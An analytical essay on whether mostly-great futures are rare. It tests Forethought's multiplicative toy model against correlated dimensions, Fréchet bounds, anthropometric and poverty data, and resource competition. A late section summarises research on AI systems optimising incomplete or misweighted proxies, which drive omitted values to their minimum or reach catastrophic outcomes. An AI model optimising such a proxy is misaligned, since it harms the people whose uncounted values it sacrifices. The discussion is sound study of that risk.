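A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01 percent of futures. If most of the expected value were there, comparing everything with the 99.99th percentile would be misleading. In the toy model, those futures account for about 0.2 percent of the expected value with five dimensions, 1.5 percent with ten and 12 percent with twenty, so the concern is minor with few dimensions but grows as more are added.

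Another problem is that the toy model uses one distribution for two purposes. The essay defines the best feasible future by a distribution over all futures, including those in which people work hard to find out what is best and bring it about. Its question, however, is about how common mostly-great futures are among those with no more of this effort than today. Suppose one future in a hundred involves a serious and successful effort and has a value close to 1. The benchmark would then also be close to 1, and the mostly-great share of the remaining futures would be about 0.075 percent with five dimensions and four in a billion with ten. The minimum of 0.01 percent would no longer apply. Whether the target is narrow therefore depends partly on how well people could do if they tried, which the toy model leaves out.

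### Are uniform scores a neutral choice?

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer no argument for uniform scores, and a toy model doesn't need one. But assuming uniform scores is a strong claim about both ethics and the future, even though it can look like a neutral way to express ignorance about how well each dimension will go. When scores are multiplied, each score is the fraction of value that remains after any shortfall on that dimension. If diversity has a uniform score, there is a 50 percent chance that an otherwise perfect future would lose more than half its value through too little diversity. This assumption needs the same support as the claim that the per-dimension odds are 0.5.

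To see how much depends on this, we can make high scores more likely, for example by raising each uniform score to a power below 1. *A random integral calculus on generalized s-selfdecomposable probability measures* (2010) gives formulas for products of such powers. Taking the fourth root of a uniform score raises the average from 0.5 to 0.8, and taking the ninth root raises it to 0.9. These roots divide the logarithms of the scores by four or nine, so the gamma distribution still gives the answer.

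| Average score | Mostly great, 5 dimensions | Mostly great, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (uniform) | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 34% |

These figures also use the 99.99th percentile as the benchmark. For the cases in the table, the distribution of scores matters more than the number of dimensions. A future with ten dimensions and an average score of 0.8 is about five times as likely to be mostly great as one with five dimensions and uniform scores. An optimist could therefore accept that value is multiplicative and has ten dimensions, and still think the target is fairly broad. But scores could also be lower than uniform ones. If they averaged one third, only about 0.1 percent of futures with five dimensions would be mostly great.

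When the average is 0.8, a score falls below 0.5 only about 6 percent of the time, and a future has a 72 percent chance of scoring above 0.5 on all five dimensions. Yet only 22 percent of futures are mostly great. Multiplying scores can make excellent futures uncommon even when serious mistakes are rare, because moderate shortfalls accumulate. The essay emphasises a different reason for pessimism, which is that a single flaw could ruin a future, and supports it by showing that slavery or factory farming can persist unnoticed. The argument from moderate shortfalls would need evidence that societies usually lose 10 or 20 percent of the available value on each of several dimensions.

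Independence is a further assumption, and fully correlated scores would behave quite differently.

### A score of zero

If a future's value is the product of its scores on each dimension, a zero on any one of them makes the whole future worth zero. This is hard to dispute for total utilitarianism, where value is population size multiplied by average wellbeing, and both have a natural zero.

Diversity and autonomy are less straightforward. If diversity is a factor that can reach zero, a galaxy of happy, free and identical people could be no better than an empty one. Someone who thinks this galaxy would be a terrible waste, but still prefers it to extinction, should reject a diversity factor that can reach zero. She could instead let the factor range from, say, 0.5 to 1, so that having no diversity at all would halve the value of an otherwise ideal future.

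But this doesn't by itself make good futures common. Suppose the five factors each range uniformly between 0.5 and 1, so that no single flaw can remove more than half of a future's value. The average future then has a value of 0.24, and the chance that the product exceeds 0.5 is only 2.4 percent. Good futures become common if the possible losses are much smaller. If ten factors each range from 0.9 to 1, the worst possible future has a value of 0.35 and the average one has 0.60. The size of a typical loss therefore matters more than whether a zero in one factor makes the whole future worthless.

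Variety can also matter without being a score that multiplies the others. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a theory of how to value populations, which MacAskill developed while working with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In his responses to readers, MacAskill explains that, on this theory, the value of a life depends partly on how many relevantly similar lives already exist, so near-duplicates add less and less. The first of a trillion identical happy lives could still be fully valuable, and the whole population would be better than nothing, but it could be far worse than a trillion varied lives. The theory therefore supports the essay's concern about clones, but it doesn't support multiplying by a diversity score, because how much variety matters would depend on the size of the population, whereas the toy model draws each score independently.

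### Futures worse than extinction

Numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a negative product, so in the toy model no future is worse than extinction. This is a limitation, because many people would think it better for a civilisation never to exist than to spread suffering wildlife to other planets, run vast numbers of miserable digital beings, or punish wrongdoers with extreme cruelty. The essay does use negative values in its discussion of moral uncertainty, where the worst feasible future has a value of −1 on two example views and −10,000 on a third, which sets no lower limit on value.

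In a forum discussion, Moorhouse replied to this concern by saying that he and MacAskill had left negative futures out of the series to keep the argument focused. He said they don't consider such futures unimportant, or very unlikely in absolute terms. MacAskill gives further reasons for emphasizing making good futures better. His rough personal estimate, from unpublished work on moral uncertainty, is that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. But he expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods.

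This reply is reasonable as far as the narrow target is concerned. Mostly-great futures would hardly be more common if 10 percent of surviving futures were worse than extinction. Leaving out such futures matters much more for the average value of the future, which is very low in the toy model (0.031 with five dimensions). The average would be negative if slightly more than 3 percent of futures had a value of −1 instead. If those futures counted four times as heavily, as at the lower end of MacAskill's range, about 0.8 percent would be enough, and at the upper end about 0.3 percent. These percentages are illustrations, not estimates of how likely terrible futures are. They show that the model's average can't be read as the value of survival unless the chance of a terrible future is very small.

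Letting scores run from −1 to 1 wouldn't fix the problem, because two negative scores have a positive product. A future that was terrible for both humans and digital beings could then count as good. Total utilitarianism avoids this because it multiplies average wellbeing, which can be negative, by the number of beings, which can't. A larger population therefore makes a happy future better and a miserable one worse, so no minimum population size counts as success in every case. Under a conjunctive standard, signs don't matter because a terrible future fails to meet the minimums.

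### What wealth and personal wellbeing can show

The essay supports the multiplicative view by analogy with wealth. Individual wealth is roughly lognormal, meaning its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce this pattern, because their logarithms add up. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that among people who care most about getting rich, those who do well on every factor become hundreds of times wealthier than those who do well on most but not all.

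The paper they cite for the distribution, by Clementi and Gallegati, is about income rather than wealth, but the bigger problem is that you can't tell from a lognormal distribution which factors produced it. Fortunes that grow or shrink by a random percentage each year also become roughly lognormal, even if talent, education and connections don't multiply one another. The toy model also has a somewhat different distribution. Its values can't exceed 1, and the logarithm of a product of only five uniform scores is still noticeably skewed.

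Even if the causes of wealth multiply, the components of a good future may not. Wealth is a means to other things, and it usually has diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of a person's wealth improves her life by the same amount. If good health doubles her wealth and a good education doubles it again, the two together improve her life by twice as much as either alone. Factors that multiply in dollars therefore add in wellbeing. The essay measures value by comparing gambles, and whether its dimensions multiply on that scale is a substantive ethical question that can't be settled by looking at how fortunes are distributed.

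Personal wellbeing is a closer comparison because people value it for its own sake. The essay lists physical health, mental health, relationships and material comfort among the factors that predict it. In a toy model that multiplies uniformly distributed scores for these four factors, someone with three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has a wellbeing of 0.07. The median is 0.03 and the 99.99th percentile is 0.79. This result is consistent with the essay's claim that a person with one severe problem could be much closer to the median than to the best lives.

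Uniform scores also imply that the median life would be worth only about 3 percent as much as one of the best, which is hard to believe. If we value lives as the essay values futures, with immediate death at zero, a person with a median life should prefer a 4 percent chance of one of the best lives and a 96 percent chance of immediate death to continuing her current life. Very few people would accept that gamble. Some would refuse because others depend on them, or because they are attached to their own projects and friends rather than to wellbeing in general. But those reasons would have to be extremely strong to explain why nearly everyone would refuse. It seems more likely that ordinary lives, with their many minor problems, keep far more of the value of the best lives than uniform scores imply.

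## When success on one dimension comes with success on others

The formula p^n and the toy model both treat the dimensions as independent. But the same cause might lead a society both to treat digital beings well and to think clearly about population ethics, or to go badly wrong on several issues. This kind of correlation can make success on every dimension much more likely without changing the probability of success on any one of them.

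### What the separate odds imply by themselves

Suppose we know the odds of meeting each threshold but not how the dimensions depend on one another. The joint probability must still lie within a definite range, which the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935:

max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n thresholds met) ≤ the smallest of p1, …, pn

The probability of success on every dimension can't exceed the probability of success on the weakest one. It also can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the separate chances of failure, and it is that low only if no two dimensions ever fail in the same future. With ten dimensions at p = 0.9, the chances of failure add up to 1, so the joint probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9. If the dimensions are independent, it is about 0.35.

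At the upper limit, one future in ten fails on every dimension and the other nine meet every threshold. At the lower limit, every future fails on exactly one dimension, which requires negative dependence. The chance of success on each dimension is 90 percent in both cases, so we could not distinguish them by studying the dimensions one at a time.

| Per-dimension odds (p), ten dimensions | Lowest joint probability | Under independence | Highest |
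|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.99 |

If p, the chance of success on each dimension, is 0.99, independence gives nearly the lowest possible chance of succeeding on all of them, and dependence can't change the result much. If p is 0.5, the highest possible chance is about 500 times the chance under independence. The independence assumption therefore matters most to people who think the odds on each dimension are fairly low, and the odds would have to be that low for thirteen kinds of mistake to make the target narrow.

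When risk analysts cannot defend a particular model of dependence, they sometimes report the whole range of possible results. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends this approach, in which the analyst holds the separate probabilities fixed and finds the highest and lowest results over every way of combining them. Partial evidence can narrow the range. In an example from Tabri (2026), *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, the separate probabilities imply that at most 20 percent of families stay in the poorest fifth for three generations. Incomplete records lower that limit to 11.25 percent, even though no record contains more than one of the three incomes. No such records exist for the distant future, so any case for dependence there has to rest on reasoning about causes or on analogies.

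*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives conditions under which the probability of success on every dimension could be zero, even if every pair of dimensions were independent. Ten dimensions, each with a 0.85 probability of success, meet those conditions, although full independence would give a joint probability of 0.20.

### One cause behind ten dimensions

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that society reasons well about moral questions. If it does, each of ten dimensions has a 95 percent chance of meeting its threshold. If it doesn't, each has a 50 percent chance. Apart from this shared influence, the dimensions are independent. The joint probability is

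0.2 × 0.95^10 + 0.8 × 0.5^10 = 0.1197 + 0.0008 ≈ 0.12

The average probability of success on each dimension is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.59. Someone who knew only this average and assumed independence would calculate the probability of meeting every threshold as 0.59^10, or about 0.005, which is about 1/24 of the true probability. Society reasons well in more than 99 percent of the futures that meet every threshold.

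The dependence between any two of these dimensions is weak. Both succeed with probability 0.38, compared with 0.35 under independence, and their correlation is only 0.13. The effect of this dependence builds up over a long list because each success is further evidence that society reasons well. The first dimension has a 0.59 chance of success. The second has a 0.64 chance if the first succeeded, and the tenth has a 0.94 chance if the other nine did. A slight tendency for successes to go together across the whole list can therefore be enough for a critic of p^n, who doesn't need to show that freedom and happiness nearly always do.

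The joint probability still declines as the list grows, because even a society that reasons well fails, on average, on one dimension in twenty. With twenty dimensions, the joint probability is 0.07, but it would be about 0.00003 if the dimensions were independent and had the same average odds of success.

Even a fairly unlikely common cause could keep the target from being narrow. Suppose a future is mostly great if it meets the thresholds on thirteen dimensions, one for each kind of mistake on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list. If some cause would give each dimension a 95 percent chance of success, all thirteen would succeed 51 percent of the time when that cause was present. A 2 percent chance of the cause would then raise the joint probability just above the 1 percent cutoff, even if success were impossible without the cause. Defenders of a narrow target therefore need to show both that the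 average odds are low and that any such cause is very unlikely.

The definition of a narrow target assumes that people make no greater effort than they do today to promote what is best, so a common cause that depends on greater effort isn't relevant here. Better education or greater prosperity could count if people pursued them for ordinary reasons, but a worldwide project to discover the correct moral theory and put it into practice would not.

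### Scores that rise and fall together

MacAskill makes a similar point about the product model in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. If the scores are perfectly correlated, every dimension has the same score U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the value of a future with N dimensions is U^N. Its average is the area under the curve u^N between 0 and 1, which is 1/(N + 1). For five dimensions, this is 0.167, compared with 0.031 for independent scores, even though the average score on each dimension is 0.5 in both cases. The median value also rises, from 0.009 to 0.031. Perfect correlation gives the highest average value possible for uniform scores. MacAskill sees this as a possible argument for leaving the major decisions to a single decision-maker, though he treats it with caution.

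Perfect correlation has an even larger effect on the chance that the product exceeds 0.5. With five dimensions, it raises that chance from 0.075 percent to about 13 percent, and with ten, from four in a billion to about 7 percent. The chance stays above 1 percent until there are about 70 dimensions. When scores are perfectly correlated, the best feasible future has a value close to 1, so a future is mostly great if its product is above roughly 0.5.

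The decline continues even under perfect correlation because multiplication compounds moderate shortfalls. A future that scores 0.8 on all ten dimensions has a value of only 0.11. Under a conjunctive standard with a threshold of 0.5 on each dimension, that future would pass, and so would half of all futures, however many dimensions there are. Perfect correlation therefore rules out a future that is excellent except for one disastrous flaw, but it still allows one that is fairly good in every respect and far below the best overall.

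### When nobody knows how easy success is

Suppose instead that the dimensions are independent and each has the same probability p of meeting its threshold, but we have no idea what p is. If we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, our probability that all n thresholds are met should be the average of p^n. This is the same calculation as for the perfectly correlated scores, and it gives 1/(n + 1). That is 9 percent for ten dimensions, 5 percent for twenty and 1 percent for a hundred. Doubling a long list roughly halves the probability. Using the average value of p, 0.5, would have given 0.1 percent for ten dimensions and one in a million for twenty.

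Averaging gives a higher answer because p^n is much larger when p is high. With ten dimensions, about 69 percent of the total comes from the one-in-ten chance that p is above 0.9. The effect is much smaller for someone who has a good idea of p. If every value between 0.8 and 1 is equally likely, the joint probability for ten dimensions is 0.42, compared with 0.35 at the average value of 0.9.

Here the dimensions are connected only in our beliefs, though the mathematics resembles that of a common cause. Learning that nine thresholds had been met would make us think success was easy and raise our probability for the tenth to 10/11. A survey of many societies could detect a real common cause, because successes would cluster in some of them. If the chance of success, p, were the same in every society, the dimensions would look independent, however uncertain we had been about p beforehand.

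A figure like 9 percent also means different things in the two cases. If p is in fact 0.5, only one future in a thousand meets all ten thresholds, and our ignorance of p doesn't make such futures more common. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future by the probabilities of someone much better informed than we are, though still unable to predict chaotic processes. If we use that person's probabilities to judge how common mostly-great futures are, our uncertainty about p becomes uncertainty about whether the target is narrow. For ten dimensions, p^10 is below 1 percent whenever p is below 0.63. Someone who considers every value of p equally likely should therefore be 63 percent confident that fewer than one future in a hundred meets every threshold, while still giving a 9 percent chance that the actual future will.

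### What the mistakes have in common

*No Easy Eutopia* describes mistakes that a society could make on different subjects, but many of them could have the same cause, such as the moral theory the society accepts. Suppose it accepts a form of total utilitarianism on which only pleasure and pain matter. This theory implies answers about population size, the nature of wellbeing, discounting the future, equality and the value of diversity. A society that follows it gets all five right if the theory is correct, but could get several badly wrong if autonomy and variety also matter for their own sake.

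If each of these five questions has a 30 percent chance of being answered correctly, and five unrelated debates settle them, the chance that all the answers are correct is 0.2 percent and the chance that all are wrong is 17 percent. If one theory settles all five and is either wholly right or wholly wrong, the chance that all are correct rises to 30 percent and the chance that all are wrong rises to 70 percent. In practice, a mistaken theory can still be right about some questions. People who accept the same theory of value could also disagree about other issues listed in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, including decision theory, which concerns how to choose rationally, and whether our world is a simulation.

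Correct beliefs also have to influence what people do. Moorhouse and MacAskill say a society might mistreat digital beings out of indifference, because of convenient errors, or because its political system lets a majority or a powerful minority overrule the people with the right views. None of these problems is specific to digital beings. A government that ignores those who can't vote may also neglect future generations, and a system that lets a powerful minority block one moral reform will probably let it block others.

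How people reflect on their values could affect even more issues. In a discussion of what goals to give AI systems, MacAskill argues that good enough methods of reflection are probably a much broader target than good enough values, because a somewhat mistaken method may correct itself, while people or AI systems with somewhat mistaken values are likely to preserve them. If he is right, a society that starts with wrong views on ten questions might eventually correct them all.

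Failures of reflection would be just as widespread. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that society might keep the values of the early twenty-first century and miss later moral progress, or that values might drift until they were worthless. People might even fear moral error so much that they suppressed the freedom and openness that progress needs. Locking in values too early is one of the thirteen mistakes on their list, but much of its harm would come from making the other mistakes permanent. Treating it as another independent threshold would therefore count some losses twice.

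Positive dependence makes failures cluster, so very bad futures become more common along with very good ones. In the example where society has a 20 percent chance of reasoning well, 4.4 percent of futures fail on at least eight of the ten dimensions, compared with 1.5 percent when the dimensions are independent and have the same average odds. In the product model with five dimensions, perfect correlation raises the share of futures worth less than a thousandth of a perfect one from 18 to 25 percent.

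This clustering doesn't matter under a strict conjunctive standard, but under a more lenient one it can reduce the chance of success. With ten independent dimensions at p = 0.9, 93 percent of futures meet at least eight thresholds. If all ten dimensions always succeeded or failed together, only 90 percent would.

### Ten measurements of four thousand airmen

We can't test independence on a sample of futures, but we can see how well it predicts other cases where people must meet several conditions at once. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used body measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel to show that designing clothing and equipment for an average man was a mistake. He chose ten measurements useful for clothing and counted a man as near average on a measurement if it was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. He then went through the measurements in order, removing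 everyone outside that range.

No one was near average on all ten measurements. Daniels also reports how many men were near average on each one separately, so we can calculate how many would have remained at each step if the measurements were independent.

| Measurement | Near average on this one | Remaining after this step | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
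| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

Assuming that the measurements are independent gives poor estimates for the intermediate steps. After six measurements, 12 men remained, about seven times as many as we would expect under independence. After nine, two remained, when the expected number was 0.05. This is unsurprising, because a man of average height is more likely than others to have arms and legs of average length. Daniels also examined 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and 62 were in the middle 40 percent of the population. If these had been unrelated to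 the nine measurements the man had already passed, the number would have been about 40.

We can learn little about dependence from the fact that nobody passed all ten tests, since we would expect the same result if the tests were independent. The result was also partly luck. Even if each of the last two men had a 50 percent chance of passing the final test, both would have failed a quarter of the time. In a sample several times larger, someone might well have passed all ten.

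Daniels's result shows that requiring people to pass every test can exclude everyone, even when the measurements have considerable positive correlation. But his tests were much harder than the minimums in most of the examples above, with a geometric mean pass rate of only 0.28. A man could also fail by being either too large or too small, and correlation helps less with this kind of test than with a minimum. If two measurements follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, both will be within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean about 14 percent more often than if they were independent, and both will be above the median 33 percent more often.

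### Hardships in the same households

A study of poverty is a closer comparison because it uses minimums. *Multidimensional Deprivation in the United States* (Glassman 2019) classified Americans as deprived or not on six dimensions in 2017, mainly using a Census Bureau survey of about 3.5 million addresses. The deprived share was 13.4 percent for standard of living (income poverty), 11.8 for education, 5.6 for health, 9.2 for economic security, 11.2 for housing and 9.7 for neighbourhood quality. If the dimensions were independent, the expected share of people with no deprivation would be the product of the six shares who were not deprived, and similar calculations give the other expected shares.

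| Number of deprivations | Observed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 52.5% |
| Exactly one | 21.7% | 35.8% |
| Two or more | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| Three or more | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Five or more | 0.3% | 0.005% |

More people had no deprivation than would be expected if the dimensions were independent, and more had several, while far fewer had exactly one. Deprivation on at least five dimensions was rare, but still dozens of times more common than expected. Some of this clustering comes from the definitions. Economic security depends partly on how many hours household members work, and housing quality depends partly on whether housing takes more than 30 percent of income, so low earnings can contribute to failure on three of the six dimensions.

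In the American data, the share passing every test was 1.2 times the independent prediction, compared with about six times in the survey of 101 developing countries. The American ratio had less room to rise. Given the separate pass rates, Fréchet's limits put the share with no deprivation between 39.1 and 86.6 percent, so it couldn't have been more than 1.65 times the independent prediction. The observed 62.9 percent is about what six independent dimensions would give at p = 0.93, slightly above the actual geometric mean of 0.90. So when p is high and n is small, p^n can be a tolerable approximation even if the dimensions are clearly dependent.

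A later paper, Glassman's *The Value Added of a Multidimensional Deprivation Index* (2021), helps to identify one cause. Using 2019 data and somewhat different definitions, Glassman found that people in income poverty were more likely than the population as a whole to be deprived on each of the other five dimensions. For example, 30.3 percent of people in income poverty were deprived on economic security, compared with 10.9 percent of the whole population. For education, the figures were 24.6 and 11.2 percent.

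If income poverty were the only common cause, the other five dimensions should be independent among people in poverty, and they nearly are. Multiplying the pass rates for this group predicts that 30 percent have no other deprivation, and the actual share is about 34 percent. The prediction is less accurate for people above the poverty line. It implies that about 5 percent of them have two or more deprivations, but almost 8 percent do. Differences in income within this group probably explain part of the gap. About 21 percent of people with incomes between one and one and a half times the poverty line had two or more deprivations, compared with 2 percent of those with incomes at least four times the poverty line.

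These surveys compare people living at the same time, so they show how outcomes are related across households rather than across futures. Income can explain why some American families lack several things at once, because some families have much less income than others. In the abundant futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, almost nobody would be poor, so income would explain little. For success on one dimension to go with success on others across those futures, something else would have to vary between them, such as the moral theory people accept or how well their institutions correct mistakes.

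## When dimensions compete with one another

A family that spends more on rent has less to spend on everything else. Hardships still cluster in the poverty surveys because family incomes differ so much. Among futures in which nearly everyone is rich, how a society divides its resources might vary more than the total. Success on one dimension could then make success on others less likely, in which case the formula p^n would overestimate the chance of succeeding on all of them.

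Suppose two dimensions share one unit of a resource, every division is equally likely, and each dimension needs at least 0.6 units to meet its threshold. Each then has a 0.4 probability of succeeding. If the two outcomes were independent, both would succeed with probability 0.16. The actual probability is zero, because meeting both thresholds would take 1.2 units.

Both dimensions can succeed if each needs an amount t of no more than half a unit. The probability that both succeed is then 1 − 2t, compared with (1 − t)² under independence. The difference, t², is large when thresholds are high but becomes tiny as they fall. When each dimension needs 0.1 units, the chance that both succeed is 0.80 rather than 0.81.

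Suppose one unit is divided among ten dimensions, with every division equally likely. A given dimension gets at least t with probability (1 − t)^9. All ten get at least t with probability (1 − 10t)^9, because each must receive t and only the remaining 1 − 10t can be divided freely.

| Share each of ten dimensions needs | Chance for one dimension | All ten, if independent | All ten, dividing one unit |
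|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 3% | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.00008 | 0 |

Any two of the ten shares have a correlation of only −0.11, or −1/9, which is the lowest correlation that every pair among ten dimensions can have at once. Ten dimensions therefore can't all be strongly opposed to one another, but weak competition across a long list can still make the joint probability several times smaller.

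Dimensions that compete for resources can still tend to succeed together if the total amount of resources varies enough between futures. Suppose half of futures have only 0.5 units to divide between two dimensions that each need 0.6, and the other half have 6 units. Each dimension then succeeds 45 percent of the time, and both succeed 40 percent of the time, about twice as often as they would if they were independent.

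Competition matters less on Moorhouse and MacAskill's measure, which compares each future with the best feasible one. If two scores always add up to 1 and the value of a future is their product, the best possible value is 0.25, and 71 percent of futures are mostly great, meaning worth at least half of that. With two independent uniform scores, only 16 percent are mostly great. The average future is worse when the scores compete (0.17 instead of 0.25), but the best possible value falls much further, from nearly 1 to 0.25. Competition is therefore a better reason to doubt that a future will meet a fixed list of minimums than to think the target is narrow by that measure.

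### Goals that leave something out

In these examples, chance divides the resources. Competition can do more damage when someone powerful cares about only some of the dimensions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) started a line of work on this problem with a model in which a person gives a robot an incomplete goal.

The person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, every attribute uses some of them, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The robot's goal, or proxy, rewards some of the attributes and omits at least one. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as resources allow.

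Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could score higher by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that the proxy rewards.

They illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community wellbeing, and wants to maximise their sum. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If levels can't fall below 0 and the system maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to 0, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, overall value rose at first, then levelled off and fell, whichever two attributes the system maximised.

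This kind of competition can make p^n badly wrong. Suppose a goal always covers nine of ten dimensions and is equally likely to omit any one of them. The nine always meet their thresholds and the omitted one never does, so each dimension succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the dimensions were independent, the chance of an acceptable future would be 35 percent, but it is zero because one dimension always fails.

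According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, the robot will end at or below any level of value we name, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem's main condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when the attributes contribute separately to value and to cost, each attribute's cost keeps rising at some minimum rate, and further units add less and less value relative to their cost.

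### How much has to go wrong

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) reviews the model and concludes that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the omitted attribute might not be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. In Neth's example, value is happiness plus beauty, neither can be negative, and resources require that 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a starting state with 3 of each but slightly better than one with 2 of each.

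The result in the second case would be different under a conjunctive standard. If the threshold is 1 on each dimension, moving from 2 on both to 4.25 on one and 0 on the other makes an acceptable state unacceptable, even though the total rises.

The condition is too strong because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, including the product model, where value never falls below 0. Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that the best feasible states all have more than the lowest level of some omitted attribute, which is enough to show that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest would be worse than the present. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things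 worse than they are now.

To defend Minimal Balance, Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over fixed resources. A settlement that left all the unrepresented people with nothing would not be a good one. Actual Balance is easy to satisfy in the product model. If the lowest possible score is 0, reducing one omitted score to 0 makes the future worthless, and therefore worse than a present that has any value.

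These results describe where optimisation ends but don't show how soon the damage begins. They also assume that one optimiser controls everything and never has enough of what it wants. In a society with many powerful groups, each group might neglect some dimension, but together they could still cover them all.

People can also change the robot's goal as it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the robot can reach the best state if people keep updating the proxy to contain the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they require, while the robot holds the others constant. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute, when people usually use a proxy because some attributes are too hard to measure. Limiting the optimiser may be more practical. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions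 under which a very capable AI system with a fixed, outcome-based goal causes a catastrophe, while a suitably limited one produces valuable results.

### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

A goal that includes every dimension can still go wrong. Neth points out that a proxy could respond to all the attributes but weigh them differently from the person's true values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such *tradeoff proxies*. Like people, they always rank more of each attribute as better, but they may trade one attribute for another at different rates.

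Their theorem assumes that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit. It concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of combinations from which we can't increase one attribute without reducing another. For any point on the frontier, Cross and colleagues can construct a tradeoff proxy that is highest only at that point. If people would consider some frontier point terrible, a sufficiently powerful optimiser with the corresponding proxy will reach it. No tradeoff proxy is guaranteed to lead to a bad outcome if every frontier point is good.

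Optimizing a proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome if the feasible region has the right shape. Cross and colleagues draw a long, thin rhombus that slopes down from the top left to the bottom right. For example, its corners could be at (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4), where the first number is the amount of attribute a and the second is the amount of b. If people value b twice as much as a, the top-left corner is worth 20 to them and the bottom-right corner only 10, the lowest value in the region. Optimizing a proxy that values a twice as much as b leads to the bottom-right corner. Even the wasteful corner at (4, 4) would be better, and it would also meet a threshold of 4 on both attributes.

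This can happen because each of the two far corners has more of one attribute and less of the other than every other point in the region. A region allows one value function's best outcome to be another's worst if and only if it contains such a point. Cross and colleagues consider this shape possible but not very natural.

The theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Their likelihood depends on how wrong the proportions tend to be and on the shape of the region. Suppose, for illustration, that a proxy gives a weight w to one attribute and 1 − w to the other, with every w between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the rhombus, the proxy leads to each far corner 40 percent of the time and to (6, 6) the other 20 percent. Each attribute therefore meets a threshold of 4 with probability 0.6. If the attributes were independent, both would meet it 36 percent of the time,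 but here both do so only 20 percent of the time.

Underweighting a dimension does less harm in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, because each extra unit is harder to produce than the last. A proxy that gives happiness four times the weight of beauty leads to 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. The total of 6 is about 90 percent of the best possible, whereas ignoring beauty gives 64 percent. When returns diminish like this, leaving a dimension out can be much worse than giving it too little weight.

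In Forethought's toy model, the dimensions don't compete. Their scores can take any combination of values between 0 and 1, so a future can approach a perfect score on every dimension at once. The Pareto frontier is therefore a single point, and every tradeoff proxy leads to it. Low scores in the model result only from bad luck.

### When agreement runs out

Dimensions that go together today might compete later. For now, hedonists and people who think wellbeing is getting what one wants agree that health and wealth are good, because these serve many different ends. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that this agreement will probably break down.

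Eventually people may have as much health and wealth as they can use, and technology may let them aim directly at whatever they think is ultimately good. A life designed for maximum pleasure might then become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Changes that improved this life by a hedonist's standards could make it no better, or even worse, by the standards of someone who values preference satisfaction. In the essay, each view has a list of improvements in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, but at some point they diverge, and a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other.

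This matters to anyone who counts both pleasure and getting what one wants as part of a good future, and to anyone who is unsure which view is right and hopes for a future that does well on both. It also limits how much we can learn from the poverty surveys, because few of those households could push any single good to its limit. Neth warns that correlations can disappear once people optimise hard for one of the correlated variables.

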